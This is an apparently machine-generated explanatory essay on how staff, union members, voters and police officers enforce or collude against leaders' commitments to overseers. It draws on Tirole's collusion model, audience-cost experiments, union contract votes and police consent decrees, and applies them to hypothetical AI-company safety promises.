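With only the two group leaders, the groups always fight. A common leader guarantees cooperation if she speaks last and Q is greater than the sum of the winner's and loser's payoffs, which is 1 in the example. Suppose the first group's leader promises his members a victory, so they will fight. The common leader can let the second group fight back, for an average payoff of 0, or persuade it to cooperate and lose, for an average of 0.5 minus her punishment of Q/2. When Q is 0.6, sacrificing the second group leaves her 0.2 better off, so she does it. When Q is 1.4, it would leave her 0.2 worse off, so she lets the group fight. The first leader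 would then be punished for breaking his promise of victory, so he doesn't make it, and the common leader can win over both groups by promising cooperation.

If all the leaders speak at the same time, severe punishments for the group leaders make cooperation almost certain. But making only some leaders accountable can leave a group worse off. If the common leader speaks last and faces little punishment, raising the group leaders' punishment, P, above 1 makes a group leader give way out of fear, and his group gets −1, which is worse than fighting.

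If product staff and safety researchers would both do better by cooperating, a chief executive who has to reconcile them resembles the common leader. If the researchers can't hurt her much, she may let the product staff win and accept the researchers' anger. The assumption that groups believe the most attractive promise is less convincing for staff who have already seen several promises fail. Levine and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that members of large groups may find it takes too much effort to judge for themselves.

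### Paying a supervisor to hide evidence

All these models give members a reason to punish a broken promise. The economist Jean Tirole instead studied people who have evidence of misconduct and a reason to conceal it. The examples in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) include foremen who cover for their workers and colonels who cover for their regiments. His 1986 model, which *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains in plain terms, shows what it costs to prevent such concealment.

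The model has a principal who owns the output, an agent who produces it and a supervisor who watches the agent. Working conditions may be good or bad, and only the agent always knows which. When they are good, he can slack off, produce only as much as he would in bad conditions, and claim they were bad. The principal has to pay him extra not to do this.

Suppose, for example, that effort e costs the agent e²/2 and good conditions add 0.5 to his output. If his contract requires an effort of 0.8 in bad conditions, he can produce the same output in good conditions with an effort of 0.3. This saves him 0.32 − 0.045 = 0.275, so the principal must pay him at least that much above his costs to get full effort.

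The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of the true conditions, which she can hide but can't forge. If she proves that conditions are good, the principal no longer has to pay the extra 0.275. But if she earns a fixed salary, she loses nothing by hiding the proof, and the agent would pay her to do so.

The most he will pay is his gain from her silence, G. Part of this is lost along the way, because the two have to disguise the payment, and only a fraction k reaches her. The most she can earn by staying silent is therefore kG, and she will report if her reward satisfies:

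reward ≥ kG

With G = 0.275 and k = 0.6, she needs at least 0.165.

The principal can also reduce G. Requiring an effort of only 0.5 in bad conditions would cut the agent's gain to 0.125 but would also lower output. The best contract generally combines a reward for the supervisor with weaker incentives for the agent. The cost depends on how the supervisor feels about risk, because her income now depends on whether she finds something. If she doesn't mind risk, the principal can lower her salary by the average reward and lose nothing. If she can't tolerate any risk, rewards are useless and the principal must accept low productivity. Even then, Mookherjee notes, she may be worth hiring, because she will readily prove that conditions are bad when they are, which suits the agent too.

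The fraction k matters a lot in practice. Cash is easy to recognise as a bribe, so people mostly use favours. A defence contractor can hire an official it has dealt with and say it chose him for his talent. Workers can spare their foreman strikes and blame senior management for their problems. Such favours may be worth less to the recipient than what the giver gives up. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* links these losses to the colluders' attitudes to risk and finds that the losses vary with the stakes, which is a reason not to treat k as a constant.

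Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, since each side can return favours later. Organisations can respond by rotating staff or using outside consultants, although an outsider often sees less. They can also replace a supervisor's judgement with fixed rules. Because organisations take these precautions, the number of known cases understates how much collusion affects them.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, shows that a supervisor can be worth employing even when nobody can verify her reports. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, which leaves no hidden evidence for anyone to find later.

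### An employee whose shares would fall

When a company makes a promise to a regulator, the regulator is the principal, the chief executive is the agent, and any employee who might find proof of a breach is the supervisor. Unlike in Tirole's model, the supervisor works for the agent, so the chief executive can reward the employee openly with a promotion or a share grant, which should make k higher.

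In an invented example, an AI company has promised to run certain tests before each release, and an engineer has records showing that it skipped them. If she reported the breach, her $2 million in shares would lose 15% of their value, costing her $300,000, and the chief executive would lose $4 million. Each dollar he spends on favours for her is worth 50 cents to her.

He can give her favours worth up to $2 million to stay silent, and she would lose $300,000 on her shares if she reported. He can therefore outbid any reward below $2.3 million. If the regulator offers $1 million, he has to give her favours worth $700,000, which cost him $1.4 million and still leave him with a large net gain. If it offers $200,000, he doesn't have to give her anything, because she would lose more on her shares than she would gain from the reward.

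More witnesses make silence much harder to buy. If N people each have the records and would each report unless he paid them, he has to divide his $4 million among them, and the reward each needs falls to:

$300,000 + $2,000,000 / N

Bribes become more expensive as knowledge of a breach spreads through a company, and with ten witnesses they total $500,000. Broad share ownership discourages every witness from reporting, and this effect doesn't shrink as the number of witnesses grows, because they all already own shares. This possibility is one reason to look at stock options when studying firms that misreported their accounts.

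Other considerations change how large the reward must be. If reporting would cost the engineer $1 million in future earnings, the reward has to rise by $1 million. If she expects the breach to come out anyway, the reward can be smaller, because staying silent protects less of the value of her shares. If she would give up $500,000 to avoid being complicit, the reward can be $500,000 lower. Someone who joined the company because of its safety commitments might report the breach without a reward.

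### A third party with the regulator's powers

A regulator can collude as well. An official who deals with the same company for years can build a cooperative relationship that helps both solve problems, but the familiarity also makes it easier for the company to capture the official, who then starts serving its interests. Rotating officials or limiting their discretion reduces this danger, but *Tripartism* (2018, the online edition of an earlier article) explains that these measures also make cooperation harder.

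In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose giving a third party, such as an environmental group or a union, the same information as the regulator, a seat at the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same power to take the company to court. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the third party. In the formula above, this is like going from one witness to two.

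The third party can also come to side with the company. It may depend on the company for money or access, or its leaders may value their place in the negotiations too much to risk it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the third party's role to be contestable, so that a rival group can replace one that has grown too close to the company. This helps only if the rival can tell that something is wrong, so the original problem of who has the evidence remains. Employees often have it, so a watchdog that staff can speak to freely should be harder to fool than one that relies on management's reports.

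They also conclude that some capture is desirable. A company may persuade a regulator to consider costs the regulator had wrongly ignored, and a third party that blocks every compromise could prevent this. An overseer that relaxes a demand after talking to a company has therefore not necessarily colluded with it.

### A backer who demands a dismissal

Outsiders sometimes press a leader to remove the person insiders trust most. In *Pink Slips From the Underground*, Foster and Siegel model this problem in armed groups, where a powerful backer wants a commander punished but a constituency that values him does not. The leader can discipline the commander privately and keep him, dismiss him, or kill him. Each harsher punishment pleases the backer more but also angers the constituency more.

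The opening case is the Pakistani Taliban, which dismissed its spokesman in July 2013. His statements had annoyed the Afghan Taliban, an important ally, which told the Pakistani Taliban to stop using its flag and stationery. Dismissing him was risky because he knew a great deal about the group and its leaders. He later spoke for a regional faction and surrendered to the Pakistani government in 2017.

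A dismissed commander can start a rival group or inform on his old one. To prevent this, the leader can pay him to withdraw quietly, with some chance of returning later. Let S be what the commander would get by turning against the group, J the value to him of his old job, and p his chance of getting it back. The smallest payment that will keep him quiet is S − pJ. If S is 3 and J is 5, this is 2 when p is 0.2 and 3 when he has no chance of returning. A stronger backer makes a return less likely and so raises the payment needed. The leader will pay if the damage from a split would be worse than the payment, after allowing for the chance of getting a useful commander back.

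An investor or government could press a chief executive to remove a head of safety whom the staff admire. The chief executive could keep him but reduce his authority, or dismiss him with a generous settlement. The settlement may stop him from founding a competitor, but it can also buy his silence about a broken promise. An outsider who sees only the payment can't tell which purpose it served.

The backer may instead demand that the leader keep a promise. In 2002 the leader of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, dismissed three commanders for extorting money from Muslims in violation of his agreement with the country's main Muslim party. He had executed deputies for insubordination before, but these three had the support of the group's influential eastern wing. Foster and Siegel attribute their survival to that support. The leader could still act on his promise, but the internal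 constituency limited how severely he could punish the people who had broken it.

### How to tell enforcement from collusion

Silence from staff is consistent with both accounts. Staff may have nothing to complain about because the leader fears them and keeps the promise, or they may have a financial reason to hide a breach. Unannounced inspections of companies where nobody has complained would help to show which is happening. Inspectors should find few breaches if staff are enforcing promises, but if staff are colluding, they should find breaches that employees already knew about.

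After staff learn of a breach and before outsiders do, enforcement should produce objections, resignations or slower work, and often a change of course by the leader. Collusion should instead produce promotions, retention payments or new share grants for the people who have the evidence. Companies also pay more to keep valuable employees, so the right comparison is with equally sought-after colleagues who don't know about the breach.

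A larger reward for reporting is another possible test. It should bring in many reports of old breaches if staff have been hiding them, but few if staff have been preventing them. More communication among staff would be a poor test because it should improve compliance either way. It helps employees organise a revolt, and it increases the number of people a leader has to pay to ignore a breach.

Share sales offer a stronger test. The engineer in the example needs $300,000 less to report a breach once she has sold her shares. If employees tend to disclose old breaches soon after they are first able to sell, they probably stayed quiet because of their shares. A rise in resignations then would be much weaker evidence, since people who have just sold shares can afford to leave for many reasons.

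## Experiments on punishing leaders who concede or go back on their word

Models of revolt, resignation and bribery all make assumptions about what turns people against their leader. Political scientists have tested such assumptions mainly on voters, by asking how they would judge a president who threatens a foreign country and then does nothing. Here the voters are the internal constituency and the threat is the public commitment.

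Real crises are poor evidence of how heavily leaders are punished for backing down. A leader who expects heavy punishment is unlikely to make the threat in the first place, so the broken threats in the historical record are probably the ones that drew the least punishment. Experimenters avoid this problem by presenting a story about a president and choosing at random what the president does.

### What it costs to back down

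In an experiment that set the pattern for later work, Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, had Americans read about a foreign country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to intervene and then didn't. The United States does not fight in either version, so the gap in approval measures the audience cost. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), who extended the experiment in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, report that Tomz found a gap of 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's government, motives and strength, as well as the American interests at stake, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. The costs were larger when the president escalated further before retreating.

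Asked why they disapproved, 72% of Tomz's respondents pointed to the president's saying one thing and doing another. But a president who backs down has also made a threat, and some people dislike threats. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, therefore added a president who makes the threat and carries it out, which lets the total penalty be split in two:

(backing down − staying out) = (fighting − staying out) + (backing down − fighting)

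The first term on the right is what Kertzer and Brutger call the belligerence cost, and the second is the cost of inconsistency. On a seven-point scale, their American respondents lowered their approval by 0.56 points for belligerence and by another 0.80 for inconsistency. About 40% of the apparent punishment for going back on a threat was therefore dislike of the threat itself.

*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (IR means international relations) repeated this test in seven democracies, with about 3,000 people in each. The table gives the change in approval on the same scale.

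| Sample | Fighting compared with staying out | Backing down compared with fighting | Backing down compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (US) | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
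| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

Respondents in every country rated a leader lower for backing down, although the average penalty was only about half that in the original study. Germans and Israelis disapproved of a leader who made a threat and then fought, while Nigerians strongly approved. Americans had disapproved in the original study but now approved, possibly because of the war in Ukraine.

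Much of this variation reflects how willing people are to use force, or how hawkish they are. The replication's pooled estimates can be used to roughly compare people at either end of a five-point hawkishness scale. The most dovish respondents would lower their rating of a leader by about 0.46 for threatening and fighting, and by a further 0.39 for backing down. The most hawkish would raise it by 0.90 for threatening and fighting, then lower it by 1.35 for backing down. Both groups end up disapproving of a leader who backs down, but only the doves also object to the threat, and they object to it at least as much as to the retreat.

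The doves' further 0.39 suggests that people who dislike a commitment may still want their leader to honour it once made. If employees felt the same way, a chief executive who dropped an unpopular safety promise might get less thanks than expected from staff who had opposed it.

The split is less clear than it looks, though. Compared with a president who fights, one who backs down has both broken his word and kept the country out of a war. Nigerian respondents, who were keen on intervention, would have rated him lower for staying out even if he had never promised anything. Their penalty of 1.96 probably reflects the policy they wanted as much as a concern for consistency.

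### Promises to hold back, and good excuses for breaking them

Levy and colleagues added a president who promises to stay out of the conflict and then sends troops, so that they could compare presidents who ended up with the same policy but had said different things beforehand. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and recorded how many approved of each president.

| What the president does | Had said he would do this | Had said the opposite | Had said the opposite, then cited new information |
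|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sends troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

Leaders lost 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. The average across the two policies, 17 points, is a better estimate of the penalty for inconsistency than the split by Kertzer and Brutger, because both comparisons behind it hold the policy constant.

The smaller penalty matters here because many promises to outside overseers are promises to hold back. An AI company that says it won't release a model until the model passes certain tests is making a similar promise to the president who says he will stay out. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", since the promise named no conditions, whereas the threat specified exactly what would trigger a response. They did not test this. If they are right, a company that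 wants its staff to hold it to a promise should write down what would count as breaking it.

When the president said that he had new information and that military experts agreed with his change of course, the penalty for sending troops after promising not to almost disappeared (last column of the table). A president who gave this explanation for dropping a threat did 14 points better than one who had never made a threat. A follow-up survey tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty on its own.

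Levy and colleagues took the idea from Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who had tested it on broken threats in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*. In that experiment, 33% of respondents approved of a president who stayed out from the start, and 39% approved of one who made a threat and dropped it after receiving new information. The six-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no evidence here that respondents punished the second president for reversing himself. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, likewise found that a stated justification reduced the penalty, and that Republicans and Democrats punished a reversal equally.

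Participants in these studies could not check the president's excuse. They read that he had received new information and had little reason to suspect that he had made it up. Employees can often check. An engineer who has seen the test results, for example, knows whether anything has changed since her company promised to act on them. Leaders should therefore find insiders easier to persuade than outsiders when the reason for a reversal is real, and harder when it is false. Staff without access to the evidence are in much the same position as the participants.

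### Whether people punish inconsistency or failure

Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, argues that voters care mainly about competence, and that the disapproval found in these experiments has been mistaken for concern about reputation. He defines competence as a leader's ability to get the result voters want or expect. Someone who reads that a president backed down has to guess why, and may conclude that the president misjudged the situation.

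Nomikos and his co-author Nicholas Sambanis tested this in two ways. They first gave some Americans the usual story but with a foreign leader. Participants still minded when the leader backed down, which they should not have done if they were defending their own country's reputation. In another experiment, they told participants whether the president's advisers in the Pentagon expected an intervention to succeed. When success seemed likely, people thought less of a president who stayed out, and the extra penalty for backing down shrank. Nomikos puts the loss of approval due to perceived incompetence at 28%, far more than the loss due to inconsistency.

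Levy and colleagues found almost the reverse when they asked respondents what they thought of the president. Worry that other countries would not believe future American threats and promises explained much of the disapproval, while views of his competence explained less and did so unevenly. Neither result is strong evidence of why people disapprove, because respondents who already dislike a president's conduct may agree with any criticism a survey offers them. Nomikos's foreign-leader experiment also fits the idea that people dislike inconsistency in anyone, even when they have no stake in the outcome.

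These explanations lead to different predictions about promises to an overseer. Suppose a company skips a test it had promised to run, the product sells well and nobody is hurt. Staff who judge their leader by results would forgive the breach, and some would admire it. Staff who dislike inconsistency would still object. If Nomikos is right, internal supporters punish a broken promise most when breaking it turns out badly, and by then the harm the overseer wanted to prevent may already have happened.

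### Leaders whom people trust to concede

People also judge a concession by who makes it. Richard Nixon, a long-standing anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in 1972, and many observers have argued that a more conciliatory president could not have done so. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea on American respondents in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, and found that they punished hawkish leaders less than dovish ones for conciliation. Respondents also had more confidence in a hawk's peace initiative than in a dove's.

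An invented example shows why that confidence can be reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that peace with a rival is a good idea. She believes a hawk would make peace 80% of the time if it were a good idea and 10% if it weren't. When the hawk makes peace, she should raise her estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), about 89%. If she believes a dove would make peace 95% of the time if it were a good idea and 70% if it weren't, the same decision by the dove should raise her estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.7), about 58%. She learns more from the hawk because he was less likely to make peace without good reason.

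In a company, this could help or hurt the overseer. A chief executive known for resisting regulators should find it easier to persuade staff who distrust regulation to accept a concession, since they will assume it was necessary. Similarly, a chief executive known for caution should find it easier to weaken a safety commitment. Safety-minded staff would assume the commitment was no longer needed, whereas they would fight the same change from someone they trusted less.

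Leaders also have to guess how their people will react, and they may guess wrong. In *When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues*, Steinel and colleagues (2009) studied this in laboratory negotiations where participants bargained for a group in which some members urged toughness and others cooperation. Hawkish minorities influenced the negotiators out of proportion to their numbers.

This could matter a good deal in Buckles's model. If a noisy minority convinces a party leader that her activist base has a strength of 0.7 when it is really 0.5, she will hold out for 0.99 instead of 0.50 and reject deals that would have left her and most of her members better off. An overseer negotiating with her would mistake a few determined opponents for strong internal opposition. The same bias could help a promise if the determined minority wanted it kept, but the experiments don't test that case because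 their hawks wanted the negotiator to yield less to the other side.

### What outsiders expect insiders to do

Internal punishment makes a promise more credible only if the overseer expects the punishment. Histories of the Cuban missile crisis suggest that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave little thought to the political damage President Kennedy would suffer at home for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, therefore reversed the usual experiment. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring state. The foreign country's leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents judged whether that leader's own people would approve.

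They expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat. Before respondents knew how the crisis ended, the threat made an attack seem more likely to them, by 21.8 points when the country was a democracy and 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship.

Respondents expected leaders to lose about the same amount of approval in democracies and dictatorships, and found both threats about equally believable, even though citizens of a dictatorship usually can't vote their leader out. They weren't necessarily wrong, because some dictators answer to powerful insiders. But the result is a little worrying, because an overseer who reasoned the same way about companies would trust a promise that staff care about but cannot enforce as much as one they could enforce by removing the chief executive.

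### Whether voters can stand in for employees

All these surveys ask ordinary members of the public, and a board member or senior engineer might respond differently. *At What Cost?*, a study of American support for international organisations, cites a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments run on both elites and the public. The two groups responded in the same direction 98.1% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to expect that senior staff also dislike inconsistency, but the comparison doesn't show that they dislike it as much.

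The bigger gap is between disapproving of a leader and acting on it, since the voters could disapprove without risking a job or needing others to join them. A 22-point fall in approval could lead to a mass resignation in one company and only grumbling in another. The surveys can therefore show which acts make people angry at a leader, but not how often that anger leads to action.

### Stock options and the decision to report

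Accounting researchers have come closer to employees' position by studying managers who find fraud while holding company stock. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that managers paid in unrestricted stock, which they can sell at once, were less willing to report wrongdoing than managers paid in restricted stock, which they must hold for a time. One likely reason is that a report could lower the price of shares they might otherwise sell.

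Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft still under revision, studied stock options instead. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price after a waiting period called vesting. The 211 participants had received options from an employer, and most were managers or executives. They read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate the company's earnings. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. The researchers varied whether the first quarter of her options vested the next day or in four years. They also varied whether the options let her buy a $30 share for $20, which makes them valuable, or for $40, which makes them worthless for now.

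Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline. The average was highest, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and about to vest. It was 5.80 when they were worthless and years from vesting, and about 5.45 in each of the other two groups, as inferred from the published averages.

This seems to contradict the idea that people stay quiet to protect their shares, because the managers with the most to lose immediately were the most willing to report. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that having something at stake makes managers concentrate on stopping the damage. They also suggest that managers who can sell their shares before reporting have much less reason to stay silent. Half of the option holders said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering the fraud, which would be illegal insider trading. This fits the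 prediction that employees will disclose old breaches soon after they are first able to sell, although the researchers did not ask participants whether they would sell or report first.

The draft also reports that holding options made no difference overall. Option holders averaged 5.69, while a comparison group of 216 salaried employees who read a version without options averaged 5.85, a gap small enough to be chance. But this is a weak test of whether options discourage reporting, because 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of dividing one group at random.

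The high averages are also a problem, because nearly everybody said they would report, which is hard to reconcile with how long real frauds can last. Scheetz and colleagues tried to correct for participants' wish to look good by also asking what other people would do, and the differences between the groups remained after this correction. Even so, the participants weren't deciding whether to risk their own pay, and the hotline in the story was anonymous. Their answers are more useful for comparing one kind of stock grant with another than for predicting how many employees would report.

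Rewards can make up for what people lose by reporting, as Tirole's condition for outbidding a bribe implies, but experiments suggest that their effect depends on the terms. Scheetz and colleagues cite Brink, Lowe and Victoravich (2013), who found that a reward from management can make people more willing to report, depending on how strong their evidence is. They also cite Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017), whose results suggest that people may become much less willing to report when a case falls short of the threshold for an outside reward. If a regulator based that threshold on the amount of money lost, an employee who knew her company had skipped a safety test might be less likely to speak up than if there were no reward, because the skipped test may not have caused any financial loss yet.

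## Field studies of unions, suppliers, police forces and misreporting firms

Union members, unlike survey respondents, may face a strike and weeks without pay if they reject a contract their leaders negotiated. When the US Congress rewrote labour law in 1947, many people believed members were more reasonable than their leaders. The new law required federal mediators to encourage secret ballots on employers' final offers. Twenty years later, the mediators had the opposite problem because leaders kept agreeing to deals that members then voted down.

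### How often members reject a contract

Simkin (1967), in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts*, counted union members' rejections of tentative agreements while he was head of the federal mediation service. In the two years to June 1967, he found 1,937 disputes in which members had rejected at least one agreement. Among disputes where a mediator joined the talks, the share with a rejection rose from 8.7% in the 1964 fiscal year to 14.2% in 1967.

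Those were the difficult disputes. Each year the service also assigned mediators to another 12,000 to 14,000 disputes, but they did not have to attend those negotiations. If members rejected no deals in those disputes, including them would lower the 1967 rejection rate to about 5%. In 31% of the rejections that mediators described in detail, the mediators had joined the talks only after members voted no, so the rejection itself had brought the case into the sample.

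The count also misses deals that leaders never made because they expected to lose the vote. Simkin reported that fear of rejection made some leaders less willing to reach an agreement. Members could therefore have opposed contracts more often than they voted against them.

Evidence from recent years is patchier. *Under the Hood* (Savage and Gray, 2025) describes rejections as uncommon in Canada, although several unions voted down deals in July 2023, when inflation was high and jobs were plentiful. In *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026), a Jacobin writer recalls executives of large American companies complaining in December 2022 that their workers kept rejecting contracts. In May 2026, over 65% of voting members of the locomotive engineers' union BLET rejected a contract with the railway CPKC, on a turnout of 71% (BLET, 2026). Rejections get more attention than approvals,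 so these examples can't show how often rejections happen.

### Why members vote no

Simkin's office asked the mediators, almost 250 of them, what had caused each rejection. They could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of about 1,520 rejections |
|---|---|
| Comparison with agreements reached elsewhere | 28% |
| Politics within the union | 20% |
| Skilled workers disliked the deal | 20% |
| Leaders had misjudged what members wanted | 19% |
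| Other groups of workers disliked the deal | 16% |
| Reaction to the company's past policies | 12% |
| Leaders had promised too much | 11% |

Several of these reasons fit the models. "Politics" often meant that a strong minority opposed a deal because the other faction had negotiated it, as a rival might in Buckles's model. Leaders who had promised too much faced something like an audience cost, because they had raised expectations and then settled for less. Overpromising ranked lower than Simkin thought many people would expect, and he suggested that most workers knew the difference between a union's public demands and what it could get.

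The mediators weren't neutral judges, because they had helped negotiate many of the rejected deals, and Simkin admits that some may have been looking for a scapegoat. They believed that leaders had not genuinely recommended their own agreement in 30% of rejections, a figure Simkin doubted. In a few disputes, leaders and managers had colluded to put forward a deal that members were certain to reject, so that they could bargain seriously after the rejection. An outsider would have taken such a vote as proof that the leader had no room to concede.

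In 62% of the disputes where members rejected a deal, they later accepted the same deal or a modified one without going on strike. The final agreement was noticeably more generous in about half of all cases. But where there was a strike, members gained little or nothing 43% of the time, after an average of 19 extra days without work. The gains may also be partly illusory, because employers who expected a rejection sometimes held something back for the next round.

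Mediators also reported that skilled construction workers often found other jobs during a strike and waited for a better offer. This fits Gehlbach's result that good outside jobs strengthen members who have already organised.

### A vote to accept lower pay

Union members sometimes approve painful concessions. In 1982 General Motors had 140,000 workers on indefinite layoff, and leaders of the United Auto Workers agreed to freeze basic wages and give up paid personal holidays, among other things. The company expected to save about 10% of its labour costs. In return it cancelled four plant closures and introduced profit sharing. A group called Locals Opposed to Concessions campaigned against the deal, which members approved with only 52% of the vote.

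*Voting for Wage Concessions* (Kaufman and Martinez-Vazquez, 1988) explains union votes on pay cuts by ranking members in the order in which they would lose their jobs. Suppose a union has 1,000 members, and refusing a pay cut would cost 400 of them their jobs. The other 600 are safe and can vote to keep their pay. If refusing would cost 600 jobs, a majority gains from the cut, provided those members couldn't earn more elsewhere.

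The deal won majorities in 116 of the company's 170 bargaining units, while the 54 that opposed it voted no by an average of 70%. Workers who thought the concession would save their jobs were more likely to vote yes, both in plants with heavy layoffs and in plants with stable or growing employment, so the immediate danger of losing a job can't be the whole explanation. Support was weakest where relations with management were most hostile.

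Cappelli and Sterling (1988), in *Union Bargaining Decisions and Contract Ratifications*, used votes from 1984 as well as 1982 and also found that vulnerability to layoffs increased support for contracts, while poor labour relations reduced it. The layoff finding is unlikely to reflect reverse causation, because car sales had collapsed before anyone voted. The finding about labour relations is less secure, because bad managers may make workers distrust any deal, but militant workers may also make relations worse.

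If the same pattern holds for other promises, an overseer should ask which insiders would suffer if the leader refused to comply. A regulator's threat to close one laboratory might persuade the people who work there to support compliance, but everyone else could still object.

### The Boeing machinists in 2024

In September 2024 Jon Holden, who led the machinists' union at Boeing's Seattle-area factories, reached a tentative agreement with the company that would have raised pay by 25% over four years. He recommended it to members because the union couldn't guarantee that a strike would achieve more, he wrote in a letter quoted in OPB's *Boeing machinists, including some in Portland, go on strike after rejecting contract* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that 94.6% of voting members rejected the contract and 96% voted to strike, and that 33,000 machinists prepared to walk out.

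Holden immediately switched to his members' side, saying the strike was about respect and fighting for the future. When Boeing made another offer in October, the negotiating committee recommended neither acceptance nor rejection, according to a statement by Holden and a fellow union president in North Platte Post's *Boeing workers reject new labor contract, extending strike* (2024). This time 64% voted no. The smaller majority could reflect a better offer or the cost of almost six weeks on strike.

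The members rejected the deal Holden had made, but he was still their president in October, perhaps because he had stopped defending a contract they hated. His agreement in September had been almost no help to Boeing in predicting what the union would do.

It is hard to tell how much of the vote was about Holden's judgement and how much was about Boeing. Holden said the members had made ten years of sacrifices and still had ground to make up. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Workers' Deal Rejection Banks on Longshot Pension Return* raised the possibility of a split between members who wanted their old pensions back and leaders who had to be realistic about the chances of getting them. The case is well known because the vote was so lopsided, which makes it a poor guide to how members usually treat a leader's deal.

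Union leaders can sometimes overrule a vote by their members. In 2018 more than half of voting workers at the delivery company UPS rejected a contract, but the leaders of their union, the Teamsters, ratified it anyway. The union's constitution allowed this because less than two-thirds of the votes were against the contract. Members later elected a new national leadership, and Labor Notes' *What Message Does a 'Vote No' Campaign Send?* (2023) presents anger over the contract as one cause. But members also had other reasons to want new leaders, and a single election can't show how much the contract mattered.

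### Police officers under court-supervised reform

Police officers decide how far to follow their city's promises about policing on the street, even though they don't vote on those promises. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police forces that show a pattern of unlawful conduct. Most cities settle, and a federal court can enforce the settlement, often called a consent decree. It typically changes police training and the rules on using force and handling complaints, and an independent monitor often checks progress. Oversight normally ends once the police force has been about 95% compliant for two years.

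Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, studied whether police reforms lasted. Of 24 forces that entered misconduct reform agreements between 1994 and 2008, 11 had reached compliance, and only three were willing or able to share their data.

| City | Federal oversight | While it lasted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | 556 misconduct allegations a year on average | 822 a year on average over the next six years |
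| Washington, DC | 2001–2008 | 563 allegations a year on average up to 2007 | 1,259 in 2009 |
| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | About 88 excessive-force allegations in 2006 | 56 in 2012 |

Pittsburgh's police eventually relapsed after the decree ended. A year after it ended, an earlier team of researchers had found the main reforms still in place, although officers strongly resented the process and very few thought it had improved their work. In 2006 the city replaced the police chief, who had been an outspoken supporter of the reforms. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012. Crime was falling, so the increase wasn't simply a response to more crime.

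This timing suggests that officers who disliked the rules mostly followed them while their chief insisted on it. The city's politicians had also lost interest. After police clashed with protesters at an international summit in 2009, the civilian review board went to court for records of the operation. The mayor replaced five of the board's seven members.

Cincinnati's improvement lasted, even though the city had made it much easier to complain. Officers used force 46% less often in 2012 than in 2002. One difference is that the local police union had signed a separate settlement with the city and community groups, which covered crime control and relations with residents. Officers may find it harder to disown a promise their own representatives signed. Chanin asks whether winning over potentially hostile groups such as the union helped, but he doesn't test this.

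In Washington, allegations jumped after oversight ended, but lawsuits over the use of force and the resulting payouts declined. People may have complained more because the reforms had simplified the complaint process, although Chanin doubts that this effect would have appeared so late.

He draws no causal conclusions from the three cities, and selection could explain much of the pattern. Forces that agree to share their records may have less to hide, and if so, relapse is more common than these cases suggest. The Justice Department also tends to intervene when a force is at its worst and leave when it is doing well. Some improvement after it arrives and some decline after it leaves would be likely even if oversight had no effect.

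Officers can also resist oversight by doing less, but Chanin and Sheats (2017) found no evidence of this in *Depolicing as Dissent Shirking*, which compared arrest trends before and after the Justice Department intervened in ten jurisdictions. The paper quotes a Seattle officer who preferred doing a crossword puzzle under a shady tree to risking a federal investigation. Officers in several other cities have made similar claims.

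Other studies did find slowdowns. Chanin and Sheats cite research on Los Angeles in which stops and arrests fell during the first two years of a decree and then recovered, and a study of Cincinnati that found 36% fewer arrests for minor offences after a 2001 riot. Resistance may be real but brief. The scandal or riot that brings in federal investigators can also change how officers work, so it is hard to isolate the effect of oversight. Officers who oppose a decree have a reason to exaggerate any slowdown, since it would be a strong argument for ending the decree.

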